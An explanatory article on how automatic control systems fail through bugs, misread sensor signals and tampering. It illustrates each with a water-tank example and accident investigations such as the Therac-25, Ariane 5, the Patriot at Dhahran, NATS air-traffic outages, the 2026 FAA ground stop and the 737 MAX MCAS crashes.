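# Bugs, misinterpreted signals and tampering in autonomous control systems, and how to design against them

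## How an automatic control system works and the three ways it goes wrong

An automatic control system keeps a physical process within set limits without waiting for a person to approve each action. Such systems balance power grids, dose the chlorine in water plants, hold aircraft on course and keep a house at the temperature set on the thermostat. Industry usually calls them operational technology. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, defines the term broadly as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Errors in these systems can move water, steel or an aeroplane, whereas errors in office software mostly lose data or waste time.

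A water tank that supplies a village is about the simplest example. The tank is 300 centimetres deep, with an inlet valve at the top and an outlet pipe at the bottom. The sensor is a float that measures the water level. The controller is a small computer that reads the float once a second and compares the level with two settings. It opens the inlet valve when the level is below 150 centimetres and closes it when the level reaches 240. The actuator, the part that carries out the controller's commands, is the motor that turns the valve. In a real waterworks, the controller would probably be a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs pumps, valves, motors and alarms.

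The system works by feedback. The valve changes the water level, the level changes the reading, and the reading changes the controller's next command to the valve. The controller's only information about the water is the reading. Its code assumes that the reading equals the depth, that an open valve raises the level, and that a closed valve lets it fall. These assumptions are the controller's process model.

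Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on computers coupled to physical machinery, writes the loop as three functions, which fit the tank well:

- The next level depends on the present level *x*, the valve command *u* and disturbances *w*, here the village's consumption: next *x* = *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*).
- The reading *y* depends on the true level and on measurement noise *v*: *y* = *h*(*x*, *v*).
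- The command depends on the estimated level *x̂* and the setting *r*: *u* = *π*(*x̂*, *r*).

The controller acts on an estimate and a setting, because the third function does not include the true level. Either one can be wrong even when the controller calculates correctly.

### One overflow, three causes

Suppose the tank overflows one night because of a bug, an error in the controller's design or code that exists before anything outside the controller goes wrong. The programmer stored each reading in a single byte, which holds whole numbers from 0 to 255. The code ran for years without trouble with the shut-off level at 240 centimetres. Then the operator raised the level to 270, still 30 centimetres below the rim, because the village wanted more water in reserve. When the water passed 255 centimetres, the byte rolled over to 0, and the controller compared 0 with 270 and kept the valve open.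 The stored level was only 44 when the water reached the rim. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that proposed a common vocabulary for the field, calls a fault like this dormant until an input activates it.

Suppose the code is correct and the setting is back at 240, but the float sticks on its guide rod at 200 while the tank is filling. The controller keeps receiving a plausible reading of 200 every second, so the valve stays open. This is a misinterpreted signal: a reading that the controller treats as sound although it is false, or true but wrongly understood. An example of the second kind is a replacement sensor that correctly measures the gap between the rim and the water but is connected to code that expects a depth, which would also flood the site.

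A system can also fail through tampering, which is deliberate change from outside to a controller's code, settings, inputs or displays. In this example, the float moves freely and the code is sound, but an intruder gets in through the remote-maintenance connection. He changes the shut-off setting to 400 centimetres, a level the water in this tank cannot reach, and makes the operator's display show a steady 230.

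The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the British regulators of major accident hazards, describes a failure closely resembling the stuck float. At a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, supervisors filled tanks by watching an automatic gauge and waiting for its alarms. The parallel with the village tank is imperfect, because people rather than software made the routine decisions at the depot. At 3.05 on the morning of 11 December 2005, the gauge on Tank 912 stopped registering the rising fuel, so its reading stayed below the levels that would have set off its three alarms. By 5.37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after six. The explosion injured over 40 people, killed nobody, and started a fire that lasted five days. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by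 winding it to the top and letting it settle, but nobody ever properly identified why it stuck.

The three overflows leave different evidence. After the bug, every part of the tank works, and the error is still in the code. The log shows a level that fell from 255 to 0 in one second, and an engineer who feeds the same readings to the same program will get the same result. Real bugs are often much harder to reproduce because, as Avižienis and colleagues note, most errors remaining in large, complex software depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. A stuck float leaves a flat line in the log. The float may still be jammed on its rod, or it may have come free as the tank drained. The log alone looks the same as it would on a night when the water level didn't change, so the investigator needs an independent record, such as one from a flow meter on the inlet, to show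 that it is false.

Tampering may leave a changed setting, a login at an odd hour or traces on the network. It may also leave nothing, since an intruder who can change a setting can often restore it and edit the log. A flat line at 230 on the operator's screen fits a stuck float and a falsified display equally well. According to Bulusu's survey, many attacks are so precise and intermittent that purely statistical detectors struggle to tell them from ordinary disturbances, and poor forensic visibility across both the software and the machinery is one of the field's structural gaps. At Buncefield, every member of the control-room staff could change any parameter in the gauging system, including the alarm settings, though the Competent Authority found no indication that this played a part.

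These causes can also combine. According to Avižienis and colleagues, an outside fault generally needs a vulnerability already inside the system before it can do harm, and that vulnerability is often an innocent programming error. If the one-byte bug is still in the tank's code, an intruder may only have to set the shut-off level to 260 to trigger it, and that number would look reasonable to anyone who checked. A float that sometimes sticks also helps the intruder, because operators who have seen twenty harmless flat lines will not investigate the next one.

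### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, while validation is checking that the specification is what the situation requires. Either check can easily succeed when the other fails.

Suppose the tank's specification says, "When the level reading reaches the shut-off setting, the controller shall close the inlet valve within one second." On the night of the stuck float, the reading never reached the setting, so the controller met its specification even as the site flooded. The controller also met its specification on the night of the intruder, because the setting was 400 and the reading never got that high. The one-byte bug breaks the specification only if "reading" means the number from the float rather than the number in the byte. More testing of the code, or even a mathematical proof of it, would not have prevented the other two overflows.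 Under Avižienis and colleagues' definition, a service fails either when it departs from its specification or when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. People may recognise the second kind of failure only from its consequences.

A better specification is hard to write because a still reading is sometimes correct. One could require an alarm whenever the valve has been open for ten minutes and the reading has not moved. Later versions of the Buncefield gauging system could do something similar by comparing the measured level with the filling data, and the Competent Authority thinks this might have alerted the supervisors in time. But tanks at Buncefield took in fuel from a pipeline while feeding road tankers, so the level could hold steady during filling. The pipeline's flow rate could also change without the supervisors being told, as it did shortly before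 the explosion, when it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour. Supervisors would soon ignore an alarm that often sounded when nothing was wrong.

### Safe states and the devices that reach them

Closing the valve is an easy way to stop all three tank overflows. A safe state is a condition in which the process can be left alone without causing harm, such as a car parked on level ground with its handbrake on. In a fail-safe design, a failure puts the process into a safe state. On a train, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a split pipe applies them. The equivalent for the tank is a spring that shuts the valve whenever power or the controller's signal is lost.

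That spring is worth having, and it would have prevented none of the three overflows. In each of them the controller was running normally and commanding the valve to stay open. Protection against a live controller with a wrong command has to come from outside the controller. An interlock is a device that blocks a dangerous action whatever the controller commands: a microwave oven will not heat with its door open, whatever the timer is set to. A protective system is a separate system whose only task is to shut the process down when a limit is passed, as a household circuit breaker does when the current is too high. For the tank this could be a second float near the rim, wired directly to the valve's power supply with no software in between. (How near the rim follows from the filling rate and the time the valve takes to close.)

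Tank 912 had such a device, an independent high-level switch that should have closed the incoming pipelines. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers apparently thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and left it off, so the switch did not work.

The gauge and switch together provided redundancy, the use of several components for one task so that the system survives the loss of one. Two alarm clocks set for an early flight do the same, but if both run off the mains, a power cut silences both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several redundant components together. The two devices at Buncefield had different defects, a sticking gauge and a missing padlock, but the same contractor installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same weak fault-logging left both problems uncorrected. The Competent Authority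 adds that each device's unreliability increased the site's dependence on the other.

Three identical computers protect well against a chip burning out, since chips mostly burn out one at a time. They give little protection against a software bug, because all three contain it. Avižienis and colleagues conclude that tolerating a reproducible design error requires separately designed versions of the same function.

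All of this assumes that stopping is safe. It is for a boiler, which cools once the fuel is cut and leaves the house cold. But in an aircraft at 10,000 metres, flight controls that shut themselves down on detecting a fault would cause the accident they were meant to avoid. Such a system has to be fail-operational, which means it is designed to keep working after a failure. A hospital's standby generator, for example, keeps a ventilator running during a power cut. The difference matters a good deal for cost and for how a designer can answer doubts about safety. A boiler's designer can answer most doubts by having the system shut the boiler off, while a flight controller's designer must decide which components to rely on when their outputs conflict and the aircraft has to keep flying.

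### Accident and adversary

Engineers have good methods for dealing with accidental failures. Suppose the tank's main float fails to stop the filling once in 100 demands, and the backup float also fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, both floats fail together once in 10,000 demands, and the owner can decide whether that is good enough. The calculation assumes that the floats fail without regard to each other or to what would do the most damage. An attacker looks for the weakest point, and one who can disable both floats will do so on the same night, probably when nobody is on site. The 1 in 10,000 figure therefore holds for failures caused by rust but can't be used to estimate the risk of tampering.

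Schneier (2001) writes in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* that reliable software has to run on "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random, while secure software has to run on "Satan's computer", where an intelligent opponent repeatedly makes things go wrong in the worst way at the worst time. Schneier takes the phrase "Satan's computer" from Anderson and Roger Needham.

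Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how an attacker's research can change the best defense. In their example, an attacker can carry out one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, and success against an undefended target costs a million lives. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting that loss to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting it to 200,000 whichever is used. If the attacker can learn nothing more, he picks B, and the defender should put everything into B, which saves 540,000 lives on average, against 480,000 for splitting the budget. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, he uses B in the 60% of cases where it would and turns to A in the rest. Defending B alone still saves 540,000 lives on average, but splitting the budget now saves 576,000, so it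 becomes the better choice even though the defender's information about the two plans hasn't changed.

Publishing the analysis can also change the risk. In another of their examples, experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who has seen the ranking considers the top two too well defended and the bottom two too difficult, so he chooses the third, and the two attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero.

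Researchers disagree about whether attacks need separate treatment. As Rios and Rios Insua describe the dispute, Ezell and colleagues defend using standard tools such as event trees for terrorism, while Cox, alone and with Brown, objects to modelling an attacker's actions like random events. Ezell and colleagues argue that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows, whether the hazard is a storm or a person. That is true but incomplete. Brown and Cox don't deny that attacks can be analysed, but they want the analysis to include what the attacker may learn before acting. Their subject is terrorism, but the argument seems to apply to control systems too. A failure rate measured on a test bench doesn't account for an intruder inside a plant's network who can read the settings, watch the operators' habits and wait.

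Different kinds of evidence about these failures can establish different things. An accident investigation can reconstruct one failure in detail, but a single case gives no rate. Forensic reports do similar work for tampering that somebody noticed. Collections of incidents show which patterns recur and have led to several competing theories of why designers did not foresee the failures, but they contain only what people chose to report. Mathematical results set limits that hold wherever their assumptions do. Experiments can isolate a cause under laboratory conditions. A machine-checked proof covers every input that its model allows, but does not show that the model fits the plant. The service record of fail-safe designs is the closest to what an owner wants to know, because it counts real demands on real equipment. Most of those demands came from accidents, though, so even a long clean record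 is weak evidence about how a design would withstand a deliberate attack.

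## Accident investigations: programming and design errors

The one-byte error in the village tank did no harm until an operator raised a setting. Investigators of several well-known accidents have found similar errors, which had been in working code for years before an unusual input or unlucky timing triggered them. The evidence is often good because the faulty program usually survives and investigators can rerun it.

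### Two events at the wrong moment

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the cases. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. It made X-rays by firing electrons at a metal target. This wasted most of the beam's energy, so X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the current of electron treatment. A turntable moved the target into the beam for X-rays and out of it for electrons. The strong beam was dangerous if the target was not in front of it.

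On 21 March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the patient was due electrons. She saw the slip, moved the cursor back up, typed "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds. The program then went wrong in four steps:

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom line, the program treated the entries as final and began setting the beam's bending magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
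2. The program should have checked for corrections throughout those eight seconds. A misplaced instruction switched the check off after the first magnet, so her correction did not register.
3. Another part of the program, running at the same time, did read the correction and turned the turntable to its electron position.
4. The machine fired the X-ray current with no target in the way.

The console showed "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested an underdose. Such messages appeared many times a day, so the operator pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but the patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads over about one square centimetre and died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the machine overdosed a second patient at the clinic in the same way, and he died within three weeks.

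AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault at first. The clinic's physicist and the operator reproduced it after much practice, once they realised typing speed mattered. Someone testing the machine would probably have typed more slowly than an operator who filled in that screen all day. An AECL manager told users the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when questioned he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

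The older Therac-20 contained the same error but hurt nobody, because separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks limited the effect to blown fuses. AECL left most of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist in Chicago linked the error to the blown fuses on his Therac-20, which tended to occur whenever a new class of students started using it. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number.

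A timing error also disabled the alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, on the afternoon of 14 August 2003. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) gives the sequence in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout*. The alarm program stalled at 14:14, and nothing on the operators' screens showed that it had stopped. Unprocessed data piled up until the program's server failed at 14:41. A backup server took over automatically, but it also took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the servers at 15:08 without asking the control room whether the alarms worked.

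Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Other companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators trusted their own screens, which showed no alarms, just as they would have if nothing were wrong. Shortly after four o'clock the failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, partly because protective relays disconnected more lines, and about 50 million people lost power.

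The bug took away the operators' chance to reduce the load on the network while there was still time, but it did not bring down any of the lines. The task force also blamed poor tree-cutting and weak planning, and the regional coordinator's analysis software was unavailable for much of the afternoon.

The software's supplier, General Electric, took weeks to find the error. The journalist Kevin Poulsen (2004) reported in *Tracking the Blackout Bug* that two processes simultaneously accessed the same data during a window of milliseconds, and the alarm program went into an endless loop. A General Electric manager told him that customers had run the system for more than three million hours without triggering the fault.

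The British air traffic failure of 8 September 2026 seems to belong with these two. NATS (2026), which runs the country's en-route air traffic control, traced it to a previously unknown defect in old software in the National Airspace System. This system stores flight plans and issues the squawk codes that aircraft transmit to identify themselves. It was processing a manual request for a code, which TechRadar's *2,000 UK flight cancellations caused by ‘previously unknown defect’* describes as entirely valid. When a more urgent task arrived, the software paused the request and then failed to resume it properly, and the corrupted result spread into later flight data. The update would have gone through normally if the urgent task had arrived a millisecond earlier or later, according to NATS's report, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *UK air traffic control outage caused by ‘software defect’* (2026).

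Tests tend to miss a window this narrow. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one urgent task arrives every minute, at a random moment, and each code request is vulnerable for one millisecond. The chance of a collision is 1 in 60,000 per request. A tester who tried 1,000 requests would have less than a 2% chance of seeing the fault, while a live system with 100 requests a day would encounter it about once every 600 days. NATS also refers to a combination of very specific events, so the real chance was probably lower.

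One layer of protection worked. When the National Airspace System detected a serious processing error, a built-in function disconnected it from the control centre for high-altitude traffic over England and Wales to keep the fault from spreading. Controllers there could still see aircraft on radar and talk to pilots, but they had to hand flights over to neighbouring centres manually. This takes more work, so NATS reduced the number of aircraft it let in. It handled 6,094 flights that day instead of the roughly 8,000 it expected.

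The first error came at about 10 in the morning, and according to Eastern Eye's *How did a software glitch lasting milliseconds ground thousands of flights?*, two and a half hours passed before anyone saw the scale of the problem. The restrictions lasted about six hours, and the backlog of passengers lasted more than two days.

NATS counted more than 2,000 flights delayed, cancelled or diverted, though news reports often give 2,000 as the number of cancellations. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the cost of computer failures, bases its highest estimate on 1,800 cancellations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m*, the Centre puts the cost to the British economy at about £33 million, or as much as £76 million including overseas airlines. NATS bore almost none of that cost.

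NATS promised a full report on root causes within 60 days. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, was not satisfied with its preliminary findings and said the government still needed to understand why nobody had found the defect earlier. She asked the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), to check NATS's findings independently. The CAA plans to publish its final report by 8 March 2027, according to CAPA's *UK NATS publishes report on Prestwick centre technical issue in Sep-2026*.

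### Numbers outside their limits

The Therac-25 had another bug, very similar to the one in the village tank. While an operator set the machine up, the program repeatedly added one to a counter stored in a single byte. The program checked the turntable's position whenever the counter was not zero. On every 256th pass the byte rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. On 17 January 1987, in Yakima, Washington, the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, and the machine fired with the turntable in a position meant only for lining the patient up with a light. The patient died in April. AECL corrected the bug by storing a fixed non-zero value instead of counting.

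An error of less than a ten-millionth of a second led to the deaths of 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit their barracks, and the Patriot air-defence battery responsible for the area never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (US General Accounting Office, 1992) explains why. After a Patriot radar first detects an object, its computer uses the object's speed to predict where it should appear next. The radar then looks only inside that region, called the range gate, and if it finds nothing there, the computer drops the object as a false alarm.

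The prediction depends on exact time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has no exact finite form, just as one third has none in decimals, so the computer had to cut it short:

- With 23 binary places, the computer can store only multiples of 1/2²³. Since 0.1 × 2²³ = 838,860.8, it kept 838,860 and dropped the 0.8.
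- The stored value was therefore too small by 0.8/2²³, or about 0.000000095.
- After 100 hours the clock had counted 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second.
- The error in the calculated time was 3,600,000 × 0.000000095, or about 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in a third of a second. The General Accounting Office estimated that the range gate would shift by 687 metres after 100 hours, roughly how long the battery had been running. It also estimated that the shift after 20 hours, 137 metres, was already enough to lose the target.

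This arithmetic doesn't fully explain the failure, because a prediction uses the difference between two times, and if both are wrong by nearly the same amount, the errors should cancel. Robert Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, gives the probable explanation. Programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to help the system track fast missiles, but did not use it everywhere it was needed. The computer therefore subtracted a time with the old error from a time without it. If Skeel is right, the incomplete improvement did more damage than the original rounding error.

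Patriot's designers had expected to use it in Europe against slower Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and to move it often, so no battery would run for more than a few hours at a time. Nobody had tested it for 100 hours. The Israelis noticed the drift first, and on 11 February they gave the US Army data showing a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours. Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries that long. On 21 February the Army warned users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took about a minute, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

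With a correct clock, the battery could have fired, but its chance of destroying the incoming missile may have been low. In a separate review that year, the General Accounting Office found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of Patriot engagements during the war.

### Backups with the same error

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence of its first launch, on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software to measure its position and motion. One guided the flight while the other ran alongside it as a backup. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to faulty reasoning about a single number.

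The units converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. This code came from Ariane 4, where the value had always stayed small, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as quickly. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value passed the limit and the backup unit shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second later and sent out a diagnostic message. The main computer treated the message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned so sharply that it began to break apart, and its self-destruct system then destroyed it, as intended.

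The calculation that failed served no purpose by then. It helped align the units before launch, and on Ariane 4 it continued for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it because they did not want to change working software.

Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of overflow in the software of Ariane 5's inertial reference units, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload to 80%, since they believed those values were physically limited or had a large margin. The units' specification did not include Ariane 5's flight path, so the supplier had no reason to test against it. In the system-level tests, engineers replaced the real units with a simulation of their output. After the accident, investigators ran the actual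 software with the actual flight path, and it failed in the same way.

The designers had designed each unit to shut down when it reported an error because they assumed the cause would be a random hardware failure, in which case switching to the other unit is sensible. But this error was in code that both units shared, so shutting down made matters worse. A unit that had kept running with its best estimate could have gone on guiding the rocket.

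NATS's failure of 28 August 2023, unrelated to the one in 2026, followed the same pattern. The subsystem that stopped was the one that converts incoming flight plans into a form that British controllers' equipment can use. That morning it received a plan for a flight across British airspace that included two waypoints (named positions along a route) with the same name, about 4,000 nautical miles apart and both outside the UK. The program needed the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace. When it could not find that point in the plan, it searched for the next one along the route and matched the name to the wrong waypoint, producing a route that made no geographical sense.

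The program's only instruction for such a case was to stop, on the principle that missing data is safer than false data. The main system disconnected itself, and the backup took over the same plan. The backup ran into the same problem and stopped too, Air Freight News reported. The sequence took less than 20 seconds, according to NATS.

The shutdown kept false data away from controllers, and four hours of stored flight plans gave the engineers some time. But one odd plan had stopped the processing of all the others, when the program could in principle have set it aside for a person to examine. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) also covers the slow recovery. The engineer on call could not restart the system from home and needed about an hour and a half to reach the site. Once the stored plans ran out, staff had to enter new ones by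 hand. The failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers and, according to Cyprus Mail, cost airlines about £100 million.

Separately written software for the backup might have handled the plan differently, although experiments with independently written programs give mixed support for this. NATS corrected the specific fault within days. The panel made 34 recommendations, one of which asked NATS to review its contingency arrangements so that flight restrictions would start as late and be as small as possible. CAA (2026) was satisfied on that point in June 2026 and closed the last of the recommendations. The next software failure, less than three months later, led to six hours of restrictions. It had a different cause, so closing the recommendations is mainly evidence that the problems found after the previous failure were addressed, though the revised arrangements may well have reduced the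 effects of the later one.

### An accident with two explanations

On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had overwhelmed older equipment on the network that carries controllers' radio and radar data. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that the network became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres. Controllers used the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked to land the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air.

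L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, attributes the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre-optic cable. The FAA has not confirmed this. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a different account on 1 December, which FedScoop quotes in *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. Bedford said a technician had tried to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and given up. The technician tried again on 13 November without knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself. He "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said, and a storm of messages spread over the backup copper line into the rest of the network.

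Bedford said this came from a preliminary analysis that the FAA was still evaluating. Both accounts may be partly true, since a forced installation could have exposed an existing incompatibility. In each account, the fault also lies outside the organisation giving it. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) points out that L3Harris did not explain why the router caused such trouble when 68 others of the same model were already running. L3Harris also said it had asked the router's manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise told the Associated Press that it had received no such request, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

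Neither account fully explains why a single router at a remote site could disrupt most of the country's control centres. Bedford told Congress that the accident had exposed an undetected weakness in the network's design. That weakness matters more than the technician's conduct, because installations will go wrong again. The network had already suffered a router failure in November 2009, after which the FAA introduced procedures to make design changes safer. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports Bedford saying he did not think these procedures had been effective. On 2 December the transportation secretary asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris's management and an audit of the FAA's oversight.

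### Mechanisms, rates and hindsight

The Ariane inquiry board had the code and the flight data, and a simulation reproduced the failure. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, even though the rocket flew only once with that fault. The finding also applies to other vehicles, because anyone who reuses a module in a faster one now knows to check whether its values could become too large.

NATS (2023) said its system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without encountering this case before, and news reports turned that into a "one in 15 million" event. NATS handles more than 2.5 million flights a year, so if each flight produces about one plan, a fault with those odds would stop the system roughly every six years. That estimate is very uncertain, because with one failure in 15 million independent trials, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 590 million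 to 1 in 2.7 million. Flight plans are also not independent, since airlines file the same routes repeatedly. The estimate covers only this bug, not the others still in the code.

Accident reports are also a poor sample of bugs, because they leave out errors that never cause an accident. For years, an error in the Therac-20 only blew fuses, and nobody investigated until the same error had killed people in another machine. Working interlocks probably prevent an unknown number of similar errors from causing harm.

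The other difficulty is hindsight. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than people who were not, even when asked to ignore what they knew. Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge cases in which something had gone wrong. Versions of each case differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of anaesthetists who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

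Investigators of control systems are also prone to hindsight bias. The technician in Arkansas who forced a router through its installation didn't know about the fault in the line, and dozens of identical routers were working elsewhere. The decision looks reckless because everyone now knows the outcome. Engineers on Ariane 5 made a considered choice about seven variables and were wrong about one of them.

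One way to correct for hindsight is to ask what information people had before the accident and how hard it would have been to act on it. The Patriot case looks bad by that standard, because the army had measurements of the drift two weeks earlier and a restart took a minute. So does Ariane 5, because the flight path was available and a test with the real units was feasible. The millisecond defect at NATS is harder to judge until the investigators explain what earlier tests covered and whether the morning's first error gave engineers enough information to act on.

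Early explanations deserve particular caution. After a Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL could not reproduce the fault and blamed a faulty microswitch in the turntable. It modified the machines and claimed they were now at least 100,000 times safer. The two fatal overdoses in Tyler occurred the next spring.

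## Accident investigations: misinterpreted signals

Investigators of an accident like the stuck float in the village tank have to find out why a reading was false, or why a true one led to the wrong action, and why no check in the design caught the error. Rerunning the controller's program would not explain the accident, because the code was correct.

### False readings taken as true

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, 189 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The aircraft had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Its main input was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too steep, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack they tended to push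 the nose up. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Indonesia's accident investigators, in their final report of October 2019, found that the Lion Air jet's left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop in Florida had probably miscalibrated it before Lion Air's mechanics fitted it, the day before the crash. The false reading set up a loop:

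1. Once the pilots had retracted the flaps, MCAS took the high reading for an approaching stall and tilted the stabiliser nose-down for up to about nine seconds.
2. The captain pressed a switch on his control column, which moved the stabiliser back and reset MCAS.
3. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS acted on the same false reading and began again.

This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

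Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that if MCAS moved the stabiliser wrongly, pilots would recognise the movement and counter it within about three seconds. It therefore rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", which allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing had checked the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. A real sensor failure also triggered a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crew had to sort out several apparent problems at once.

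Boeing had some evidence against its assumption. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by a US House committee. During certification, Boeing employees nevertheless declared special training on the software unnecessary, according to dpa-AFX's *Software-Problem verzögert Zulassung neuer Boeing-Variante*. The article attributes the crashes mainly to software that intervened too strongly. That explanation is fair but incomplete, because MCAS would have stayed inactive on both flights if the sensor reading had been correct.

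In Ethiopia the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one never showed more than about 15. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed the sensor's failure on an electrical defect from the factory, while American and French investigators thought a bird had probably struck it.

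Regulators began letting the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also activates only once each time the angle rises, and weakly enough that the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

Comparing sensors is not enough if the comparison has a gap. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes such a case on Qantas flight 72 on 7 October 2008. The Airbus A330 had three independent units for measuring its motion and the air around it, but its flight control computers acted on false data from one of them. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when that unit began sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later the computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds and threw almost everyone without a seat belt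 to the ceiling. It injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

The computers had a filter for this kind of data. Normally they averaged the angles of attack from units 1 and 2 and used unit 3 for comparison. If unit 1 or 2 suddenly differed from the other two, they ignored the new reading and used a memorised value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first arrived just as the memorised value expired, so it went into the average. For example, if the true angle were 2 degrees and the spike read 50, the average would be 26 degrees, far beyond the stall angle, and a computer acting on it would push the nose down hard.

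Airbus had reviewed, simulated and tested the system in 1991 and 1992 without finding the gap, and the ATSB concluded that this work had not fully considered frequent spikes. The unit's built-in tests also did not detect the problem, so it labelled the false angles as valid. The unit had probably attached the value of one quantity to the name of another, so that an altitude, for example, could arrive marked as an angle. The investigators never found the trigger. They judged a software bug, a hardware fault and radio interference unlikely, and had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

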